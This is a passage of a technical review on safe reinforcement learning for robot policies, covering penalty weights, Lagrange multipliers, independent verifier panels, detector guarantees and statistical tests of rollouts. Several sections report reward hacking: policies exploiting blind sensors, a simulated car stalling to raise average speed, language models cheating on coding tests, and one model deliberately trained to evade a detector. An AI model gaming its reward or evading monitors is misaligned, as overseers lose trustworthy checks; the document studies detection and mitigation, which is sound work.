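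Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within one run. They rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on a simulated navigation task, training behaved very differently in the three cases without the rescaling and almost identically with it.

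Some code also rescales the whole update. According to its documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO divides the combined signal by λ + 1 to keep it from growing with λ. Raising λ from 9 to 99 therefore increases the safety penalty's share of the signal only from 0.9 to 0.99, but cuts the task's share from 0.1 to 0.01.

The Adam optimiser has a similar effect because it rescales each parameter's steps. Where the penalty already dominates, a tenfold increase in λ makes the gradient about ten times larger, but Adam soon divides it by a number about ten times larger, so the steps stay about the same size.

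Normalising rewards can separate the two weights even further. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, study a method that runs the policy several times from the same start and compares the results. It gives each rollout an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. If the program adds the reward and penalties together before this step, the effective weight of penalty k becomes

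λₖ × σₖ / σ_total

where σₖ is the standard deviation of that penalty within the group and σ_total is that of the combined score.

The effect of a fixed penalty weight depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose a robot makes eight attempts at the cup task, with a reward of 1 for placing the cup and a penalty weight of 0.01 for touching the vase. If all eight succeed and one touches the vase, the scores are seven 1s and a 0.99. The rollout that touches the vase gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would get if the weight were 1. If only four attempts succeed, one of them with a touch, that rollout gets +0.98 and the clean successes get +1.00, so training encourages both almost equally.

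Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in a simple gridworld while avoiding lava. When they added the goal and lava terms before normalising, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to bring visits to lava close to their minimum. When they normalised each term separately and then applied the weights, the rate of lava visits changed gradually as the weight rose.

In a simulated driving benchmark, the same team fine-tuned a vision-language model with equal weights on four scores: avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a combined score for progress, comfort and similar qualities. Progress on the test scenes rose from 0.84 to 0.97, but the share of scenes in which the car stayed in the drivable area fell from 78.9 to 62.5 per cent. The three safety scores fell by a total of 0.33, while progress, which is only part of the fourth score, rose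 by 0.13. That looks like a poor trade even at equal weights, so the nominal weights alone probably don't explain it. Normalisation may be part of the reason, but the test scenes were also chosen to be difficult, and normalising each score separately raised drivable-area compliance only to 66.1 per cent.

When every rollout in a group fails, a penalty can also be the only difference between their rewards, as in *RoboHarness-RL* (2026). This method trains a vision-language model to operate a robot arm and subtracts up to half the success reward if the model keeps querying the scene without acting after a failed completion check. It skips any group whose rewards span less than 0.05, so small differences in stalling don't drive an update by themselves.

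### When the two gradients conflict

The cosine between the task and penalty gradients measures whether improving one makes the other worse:

cos φ = (g_task · g_pen) / (‖g_task‖ × ‖g_pen‖)

Here g_task is the gradient of the task loss and g_pen is the gradient of the unweighted penalty. If the cosine is negative, a small step that lowers the task loss raises the penalty. The sign reverses when a paper uses the gradient of a reward instead of a loss. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore counts a positive product of the reward and cost gradients as a conflict, whereas *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) counts an angle above 90 degrees as one.

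The cosine and the effective weight together determine whether the penalty is about to rise. A gradient step of size η on the weighted sum changes the penalty by approximately

−η × (g_task · g_pen + λ‖g_pen‖²)

The penalty rises when the effective weight is smaller than −cos φ. If cos φ is −0.5, the penalty rises at an effective weight of 0.3 and falls at 0.7. This calculation holds for small steps of plain gradient descent.

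A cosine that stays negative means that the safety limit is holding back performance on the task, but the policy may still be respecting the limit. When the gripper in the earlier example moves exactly at its speed limit, going faster would lower the imitation loss but break the limit, so the cosine is −1 at the best safe solution. The cosine is also −1 whenever training on a weighted sum settles with both gradients non-zero, because the gradients must cancel. The violation log is therefore needed to tell a policy that respects its limit from one that has settled above it.

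The cosine can also miss a conflict. If the elbow has no sensor, contact there produces no penalty gradient. A conflict in the few states near the vase can disappear in a batch where the two gradients mostly agree, which is another reason to split the data by phase. Noise pushes the cosine towards zero. If each gradient estimate contains independent noise as large as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.8 is measured as about −0.4.

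*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) measures conflict in action space instead of parameter space. For the arm, this would mean comparing the movement that most improves the task with the one that most reduces cost in the same state. This comparison leaves out interference between states that share network parameters, so the action-space cosine can differ from the parameter-space cosine.

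One can also compare each gradient with the update that training actually made, which includes the optimiser's rescaling. *SB-TRPO* (2025) did this on simulated tasks and found that two earlier constrained methods mostly moved the policy at about 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient. Much of their training time went into recovering from violations without improving task performance. A robot arm that has started to freeze under a heavy penalty might show the same pattern.

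### Reading the multiplier

If training adjusts λ to meet a limit, the way λ changes over time is another sign. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) learns a separate multiplier for each state. It takes a multiplier of zero to mean that the limit doesn't restrict the policy in that state, a finite positive value to mean that the policy is at the limit, and endless growth to mean that no policy can meet the limit there.

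A steady λ measures how much the expected reward would rise per unit of loosening the constraint. If λ settles at 30 for a limit on the touch rate, allowing one more touch per hundred rollouts would raise the expected reward by about 0.3. This holds only if training has converged. The value of λ also depends on the reward scale, so doubling every reward doubles λ.

The return lost to a stricter safety limit can vary a lot between tasks. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight simulated tasks. With the multiplier chosen for each limit, loosening the limit from 10 to 25 raised the return from 5.8 to 23.8 on a task of reaching goals past hazards, but only from 43.4 to 45.2 on a task of moving in circles. A strict limit can be worth keeping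 when it reduces the return only slightly. In *SB-TRPO*'s tests, loosening the limit for other methods from zero to 15 increased safety violations on the easier tasks but barely improved rewards.

Oscillation in the cost and the multiplier suggests unstable updates. Stooke and colleagues observed it on a simulated four-legged robot, where the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, peaking just as the cost dropped back to its limit. Random noise does not have this regular lag.

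A smooth cost curve doesn't rule out instability. When Stooke and colleagues made the multiplier λ react much faster, the cost oscillations disappeared, but λ jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward. A heavily smoothed plot of λ would hide those jumps.

A multiplier that grows endlessly is harder to interpret. Ramirez and colleagues call such growth a useful diagnostic, since it often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring a simulated game character never to touch the ground. The multiplier kept rising until training became unstable and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they normalised the multipliers and the reward's weight to sum to one. In a normalised run, the warning sign is a multiplier stuck near its maximum.

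The same sign can appear when a safe policy exists but training hasn't found it. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists both imperfect training and badly designed constraints as causes of infeasibility, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that discovering safe behaviour can take a long time. If the multiplier is still rising while the cost falls, the run may just need more updates.

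Girgis and colleagues' driving experiment produced a false alarm of this kind. They required the car to stay in the drivable area in 99 per cent of scenes. When they added the terms before normalising, the constraint's weight rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell almost to zero, but the policy still missed the target and progress kept increasing. Compliance on the test scenes was 88.7 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent when they normalised the terms separately. Higher compliance was clearly possible, since a rule-based planner with privileged information about the scenes reached 98.8 per cent.

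A multiplier near zero can also be misleading, because λ falls to zero both when the policy is safe and when the sensors miss its contacts.

### Counting violations throughout training

An oscillating policy may be under its limit only by luck when training stops. If its cost swings between 10 and 40 around a limit of 25, about half the checkpoints exceed the limit, and a developer who saves the one with the lowest cost will underestimate the policy's typical cost.

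Stooke and colleagues add up the cost above the limit over all training iterations. On a simulated four-legged robot, a more stable multiplier update achieved high rewards with much less accumulated excess than the standard update could. Belouadah and colleagues report the share of epochs over the limit after the first 30 per cent of training, the number of epochs each recovery takes, and the fraction of reward the policy keeps during recovery. With their own method on a simulated humanoid, recoveries took an average of 2.3 epochs where the cost responded weakly to changes in the policy, and 6.2 where it responded strongly. Two runs with equal final costs could differ widely on these measures.

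These counts should use costs from the environment where the robot acts. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) shows that a policy can meet its cost limit in a learned model of the environment and still exceed it in the environment itself, because of errors in the model.

On a real arm, any violation during training may break something. In simulation, a high violation count may only reflect early exploration, so it doesn't prove that the final policy is unsafe. A low count doesn't prove safety either if the sensors miss some contacts.

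### Raising the weight from a checkpoint

The signs so far are correlations in a log. A developer can test the effect of the penalty weight λ by making two copies of a checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state, and raising λ in one of them, perhaps threefold. Both copies train for the same number of updates on the same task layouts, ideally with several random seeds. If λ is a multiplier that training adjusts automatically, the developer has to freeze it in both copies, or the adjustment would undo the change.

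No published study appears to have validated this test, so the interpretations below are inferences from the five causes of a touched vase described earlier.

| Result of raising λ | Likely cause | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Violations fall and the task gets slightly worse | The policy was trading the penalty away | The arm may simply be moving less |
| Logged violations fall, but a separate sensor records more contact | The penalty misses some violations | The other sensor may be counting harmless contact |
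| Violations stay the same | The demands conflict, or training can't find a safe policy | The effective weight may not have changed |
| Violations fall only on the training layouts | The policy doesn't generalise | The new layouts may be harder |
| Violations rise | The larger weight has disrupted training | The difference may be due to the random seed |

The closest evidence comes from comparing separate training runs. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the maximum penalty weight, λ, for policies that learned from recorded data. On a simulated drone task, the average cost was 13.3 times the limit with a maximum of 2, 0.23 times the limit with a maximum of 5, and zero with a maximum of 10. One would expect the high cost in the first run if the weight was too low. Cao and Borrelli's simulated race car showed the opposite result.

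How far to raise λ depends on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest fixed multiplier that kept the average return above 75 per cent of its value at λ = 0. That multiplier ranged from 1 to 30 across five simulated tasks. A similar rule could keep the test from raising λ so far that the arm stops moving.

The test needs enough rollouts to detect a change. If the true touch rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, 100 rollouts per copy will often fail to show the drop clearly, because the standard error of the difference is 3.7 percentage points. With 500 rollouts per copy, the standard error is 1.7 points. Even with enough rollouts, a short branch explores only policies close to the checkpoint. If the safe path runs around the other side of the vase, the arm may keep hitting the vase after λ rises, although a new run with the higher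 weight could find the safe path.

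## Testing checkpoints with measures the policy was not trained on

If the arm in the cup task has contact sensors only in its fingertips, the logged contact penalty is zero whether its elbow clears the vase or hits it. The training loss doesn't reveal the collision either. *EvalStop*, which concerns language models, notes that this loss keeps falling while a model is hacking its reward. Detecting the collision requires a measurement that isn't part of the objective, such as a reading from a sensor on the vase.

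### Scoring every checkpoint twice

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies, proposes a protocol for using such measurements. A verifier is any program, model or person that judges whether a rollout succeeded and stayed safe. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), the developer scores a batch of rollouts with the verifier used in training. A panel of verifiers that had no influence on training then scores the rollouts that passed, and the developer reports the fraction that the panel rejects. If that fraction keeps growing, the policy is learning to satisfy the training verifier rather than to do the task safely.

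The survey also defines a ratio that compares the first checkpoint with the last:

confirmed share of the gain = Δ_panel / Δ_proxy

Δ_proxy is the rise in the training verifier's score, and Δ_panel is the rise in the panel's score. A ratio of 1 means both scores rose by the same amount, and 0 means the panel's score did not change. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the verifier's score rose.

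For the cup task, the panel could start with contact sensors on the vase and along the whole arm, or the full contact record if the arm is simulated. A second check could be to rerun the simulation with steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10, to catch collisions that happened between steps and contact forces that the simulator had underestimated. Finally, a person could watch a random sample of runs, filmed from two sides, without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

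The results below are invented. "Clean" means the verifier detected no touch. Every rollout that fails the fingertip check also fails the panel.

| Checkpoint | Clean by fingertip sensors | Clean by panel | Passed rollouts that the panel rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 96% | 82% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 99% | 70% | 29.3% |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, the fingertip score rises by 10 points and the panel's score by 8, so the ratio of the panel's change to the fingertip change is 0.8. By checkpoint 4, the fingertip score is up 19 points and the panel's score is down 8, a ratio of −0.42. A developer who had only the fingertip sensors would choose checkpoint 4, the worst of the four.

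Wan and colleagues advise reporting both differences as well as the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when Δ_proxy is small. If the fingertip score rises by one point and the panel's score by two, the ratio is 2, though both changes may be noise. The panel will also reject some good rollouts. If each of its three members wrongly rejects 2 per cent of clean rollouts, and their errors are independent, the panel rejects almost 6 per cent of them. A rejection rate that climbs during training is therefore more informative than one that is high from the start.

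A panel of measures adds little if they all have the same blind spots. For example, three cameras on one side of a robot arm can all miss its elbow. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar weakness in language model training in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They found that an existing defence, which retrains the reward model on answers that several reward models disagree about, was much less effective than their own method. They attribute this to the reward models sharing the biases of their training data. In programming tasks, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge caught clear cases of cheating very well, and that adding held-out tests barely improved detection.

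Different panel members can make different kinds of errors. People can misjudge a video, as they did with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object, and Wan and colleagues note that studies rarely report the error rate of human labels. They also describe a video simulator, GE-Sim 2.0, where one verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between generated rollouts and recorded video of the same tasks. A panel member that works well on real footage may therefore need a separate test before it scores simulated footage.

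The panel is independent only as long as nobody trains on it. Adding the vase sensor to the penalty improves the penalty but removes that sensor from the panel. Choosing a checkpoint by its panel score is a milder problem because the policy is not trained to exploit the panel's errors, but the best score among 40 checkpoints is probably partly luck. Keeping one measurement out of the selection and using it for a final test avoids this.

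### Why a failure detector loses its guarantee

Some failure detectors come with a statistical guarantee, such as catching 95 per cent of touches. The guarantee usually comes from conformal prediction, which sets the alarm threshold using rollouts whose outcomes are known.

Suppose a detector gives each rollout a danger score based on camera images. The developer collects 99 rollouts in which the arm touched the vase, sorts them by score and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest. If another touching rollout comes from the same pool, its score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places are below the threshold, so the detector has a 5 per cent chance of missing the touch. This holds even for a crude detector, although it will raise many false alarms. But the argument requires the new rollout and the old ones to be interchangeable, which statisticians call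 exchangeability.

Training against the detector breaks this condition. Suppose the arm touches the vase in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, and the detector catches 95 of the touches and misses five, all made with the elbow. If every alarm now brings a penalty, training reduces the 95 detected touches, but the penalty doesn't discourage the other five. Once the 95 are gone, the detector misses every remaining touch. The arm is still safer, with five touches instead of 100. But if the elbow path saves time, training can make elbow contact more common without raising any alarms.

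Wan and colleagues conclude that such guarantees hold for a frozen policy and weaken for a policy trained against the detector. A developer can recalibrate on newly labelled rollouts, but the next round of training changes the policy again. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantee holds only in the long run, not for any particular number of rollouts.

A detector can still be useful in training without its guarantee. Beigi and colleagues trained one language model to exploit a reward model while evading a detector, and trained the detector on that model's attempts. They then froze the detector and trained an ordinary model, using the detector to scale down the reward for suspicious answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of cheating on coding tests was 3.8 per cent before reinforcement learning, 56.9 per cent after standard training and 18.4 per cent after training with the detector.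 Using the detector prevented most of the increase, but the final rate was almost five times the initial one.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) brought cheating closer to zero with a detector that reads a model's internal activations. They built it on a coding model that did not yet cheat, using examples of cheating and honest work written by a different model. Reinforcement learning then produced a version that often cheated. On 553 answers from this version, the unchanged detector flagged every answer labelled as cheating, plus 14 others. The labels depended only on the final answer, and ten of those 14 had passages about cheating in their earlier reasoning. When they used the detector to guide training, cheating stayed near zero even in runs twice as long as the original. This is good evidence that training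 against a detector does not always defeat it, although a robot arm has no written reasoning for such a detector to follow.

### Detecting reward hacking automatically

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of when reward hacking appears. It distinguishes rewards that give the right goals the wrong weights, rewards that measure a goal by the wrong quantity, and rewards that cover only part of the time or space in which the goal matters. For the cup task, examples would be a penalty weight that is too low, a penalty on commanded force instead of contact force, and contact sensors only in the fingertips.

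In one simulation by Pan and colleagues, a policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows down the more numerous cars on the highway. This raised the average speed but left the stopped car stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. It means that safe behaviour in a small network is weak evidence that a larger one will behave safely.

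They also proposed detecting such policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, but none of their detectors worked well on every task. For the cup, the trusted policy could be one cloned from careful demonstrations. The comparison might miss an elbow that passes 2 centimetres lower than before, or flag a safe path only because it is new.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested six detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated locomotion and gridworlds. The figures here are from the 2025 version, which they revised in January 2026 and retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

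One detector compares the ratio of proxy reward to true performance with its usual value. Another learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags unusual ones. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that 21.3 per cent involved hacking. Across the labelled episodes, 78.4 per cent of those the combined detectors flagged were hacked (precision), and the detectors flagged 81.7 per cent of all hacked episodes (recall). The best general-purpose anomaly detector had a precision of 72.4 per cent and a recall of 67.1 per cent.

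Precision would be much lower for rare violations. Those figures imply that the detectors wrongly flag about 6 per cent of normal episodes. If a robot arm hacked its penalty in 10 of 1,000 rollouts, the detectors would catch about eight of those 10 but also flag about 60 normal rollouts, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

These detectors also need an independent measurement, because the detector that contributed most to the combined result requires a measure of true performance. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs a well-defined true objective. They also acknowledge that they labelled the other 13,091 episodes by agreement among the detectors, so they calculated accuracy only on the expert labels.

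In one study, hacking appeared gradually in 67 per cent of cases, suddenly in 24 per cent and intermittently in 9 per cent. A developer who tests only a few checkpoints can easily miss intermittent hacking.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the training step at which hacking begins. They trained a small language model on scores from a language-model judge and deliberately made the scoring flawed by having a second judge add a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. This let them track the score with and without the bonus. They set the onset at the first step where the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the irrelevant feature, both smoothed, had each passed a threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the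 most common result.

Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, Wang and colleagues measured how often the irrelevant feature occurred in good answers compared with bad ones. On each of their two datasets, the features more closely associated with good answers led to hacking earlier. The same measurement would be easy to make in the cup task. If early rollouts that brush the vase also tend to be the ones that place the cup, the policy may learn to brush the vase earlier in training, although six runs on language models are weak evidence for that prediction.

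The team then gave an AI agent the training logs without the clean scores or the bonuses and asked it to find when hacking began. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed a shortcut, measured how common it was and narrowed down the starting step. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average, with one run accounting for most of the error. A simpler monitor that judged reasoning one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Comparing early and late rollouts side by side should also help people who review robot videos, since a path that shifts by a few millimetres per checkpoint looks normal in any single clip.

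Little of this testing has been done on robot policies. Shihab and colleagues included a simulated robot control task, in which hacking policies gained 78 per cent in speed and lost 43 per cent in precision. Wan and colleagues, whose literature search ended in early July 2026, found no robotics study of how far training can raise a learned verifier's score before the score stops tracking task performance. They also found no shared benchmark for how easily a policy can exploit a verifier. They note that the simulators and training code needed for the panel protocol are already public. Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment comes closest, because it compared a learned reward with true outcomes on a simulated and a real arm.

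### What a run of clean rollouts proves

Even a perfect verifier can't establish a low touch rate from a few rollouts. If the arm touches the vase with probability p in each rollout, independently of the others, then n rollouts are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest touch rate that is still compatible with n clean rollouts at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

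| Clean rollouts | Highest compatible touch rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A developer who sees no touches in 120 rollouts can therefore rule out a rate of 5 per cent but not 2 per cent. A single touch in 120 raises the upper bound on the rate to 3.9 per cent. At a minute per rollout, a real arm would need about 50 hours to complete the last row of the table, and the bound would apply only to layouts like those tested.

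The formula assumes that the developer fixed the number of rollouts in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every touch will eventually get 120 clean rollouts in a row from almost any policy. Wan and colleagues point to trials that set and report their budget before they start, and to statistical tests that remain valid even if the experimenter decides during the trial when to stop.

Picking the checkpoint with the fewest touches causes a similar error. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true touch rate of 2 per cent, and the developer runs each one 50 times. About seven of them will have no touches by chance. The developer can choose one of the seven, but needs new rollouts to estimate its touch rate.

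Simulation makes large samples easier to collect, but the simulated touch rate may be wrong. SureSim, another method in Wan and colleagues' survey, runs a small number of real trials alongside simulated ones and shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference between the two. If touches are rare, a few dozen real trials may contain none, so the correction is uncertain. It would also need to be recalculated after retraining.

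### Counting seeds separately

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies with very different safety records. On Cao and Borrelli's race car, one of six seeds accounted for almost half the violating episodes at one penalty weight.

Pooling the rollouts from several seeds hides differences between the trained policies. A training method might produce a policy that never touches the vase nine times out of ten and, the tenth time, one that touches it in 30 per cent of rollouts, for an average touch rate of 3 per cent. If each of 120 rollouts came from its own training run, there would be a 2.6 per cent chance that none of them touched the vase. But if the developer trains five policies and runs each 24 times, that chance rises to 59 per cent, because all five policies are likely to be good ones.

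The 2.5 per cent bound is therefore too optimistic for the training method, because the 120 rollouts come from only five independent training runs. With five good runs out of five, the method could still go wrong up to 45 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. A developer who plans to deploy one particular policy can run all 120 rollouts on it, and the 2.5 per cent bound then applies to that policy. A paper that recommends a penalty or a training algorithm needs more seeds and should list the violations for each seed.

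### Reporting safety together with success

An arm that has frozen under a heavy penalty has a touch rate of zero. Reporting success next to the touch rate exposes the frozen arm, but two separate averages still leave out whether the touches happened in the successful rollouts. These invented results for 100 rollouts per policy separate the four possible outcomes:

| Policy | Placed, clean | Placed, touched | Not placed, clean | Not placed, touched |
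|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Policies A and B both place the cup in 80 per cent of rollouts and touch the vase in 10 per cent. Policy A touches the vase only in rollouts where it places the cup, so the touches may be a shortcut that increases reward. Policy B touches it only in rollouts where it fails, which looks more like poor control. Counting only successes without a violation, as Tayal and Nambi do, gives 70 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, and correctly scores the frozen arm at zero. However, this measure does not distinguish a harmless failure from a broken vase, so the violation rate needs to be reported as well.

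### Searching for failures

When layouts are chosen at random, most rollouts test easy cases. Suppose the vase stands very close to the arm's path in 2 per cent of layouts, where the arm touches it half the time, and that the touch rate is 0.1 per cent everywhere else. The overall rate is about 1.1 per cent, so there is a 27 per cent chance that 120 random rollouts will include no touches. If the developer instead runs 60 of the 120 on layouts with the vase very close to the path, about 30 of them will involve a touch.

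Those 30 touches do not mean that the arm will hit the vase in a quarter of its rollouts in normal use. To estimate the overall touch rate, the developer has to weight each group's rate by how often that group occurs: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001. This requires knowing how common the difficult layouts are. An automatic search that keeps moving the vase until the arm hits it doesn't measure that, so it produces a list of failures rather than a touch rate. If the search finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on the range of layouts it tried.

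Near misses can guide the search. Temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen and when, gives each rule a margin that is positive if a rollout satisfies the rule and negative if it doesn't. If the arm must stay at least 1 centimetre from the vase until the cup is on the shelf, a closest approach of 3 centimetres has a margin of 2, and one of 0.4 centimetres has a margin of −0.6. The search can move the vase in whichever direction lowers the margin, even before the arm touches anything.

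Learned video simulators offer another way to test difficult cases. Wan and colleagues describe VeoEval, which runs robot policies in generated video under normal, unfamiliar and adversarial conditions, and a person scores the results. But a generated rollout may end in success where the real robot would have failed. Running the worst cases on the real robot, with a cheap substitute for the vase, would catch some of these errors.

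The same kind of search can target the verifier instead of the policy. Wan and colleagues recommend looking for rollouts that a verifier wrongly accepts, because training is likely to move a policy towards them. To test the fingertip sensors, a developer could steer the arm into the vase in many ways and record which contacts produce no penalty. That would reveal the elbow problem before anyone trained a policy. According to the survey, robotics researchers have not yet run such searches on learned verifiers.

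### Safety benchmarks for vision-language-action models

Benchmarks for VLAs have started to measure safety separately from success. SafeVLA-Bench, which allows other objects to move at most 5 millimetres, reports task success and constraint satisfaction separately. *SafeManip* (2026) checks recorded manipulation rollouts against rules in temporal logic. Summarising the results of such benchmarks, Wan and colleagues report that policies which complete more tasks are not safer. A developer therefore can't replace a safety test with a high success rate.

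ASIMOV turns real injury reports into written scenarios and videos and measures how well a vision-language model recognises the danger and decides to intervene. A good score could qualify a model for a panel that reviews robot videos, but it would not show that a policy built on that model moves safely.

Another recent tool, Provael, attacks VLAs in simulation and counts an attack as successful if the robot enters a region defined as unsafe. It also reports how often that happens without an attack. For the one policy measured so far, it happened in two of 50 rollouts. With so few rollouts, the true rate could be between about 0.5 and 14 per cent, so an attack that succeeds 10 per cent of the time may have had no effect.

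Li and colleagues observe that safety benchmarks for VLAs have not kept pace with the models' capabilities. A public benchmark also stops being independent once developers train on its safety checks. A policy could then learn to move no object in the benchmark's scenes by 5 millimetres or more, and still knock over a tall vase elsewhere that tips more easily.
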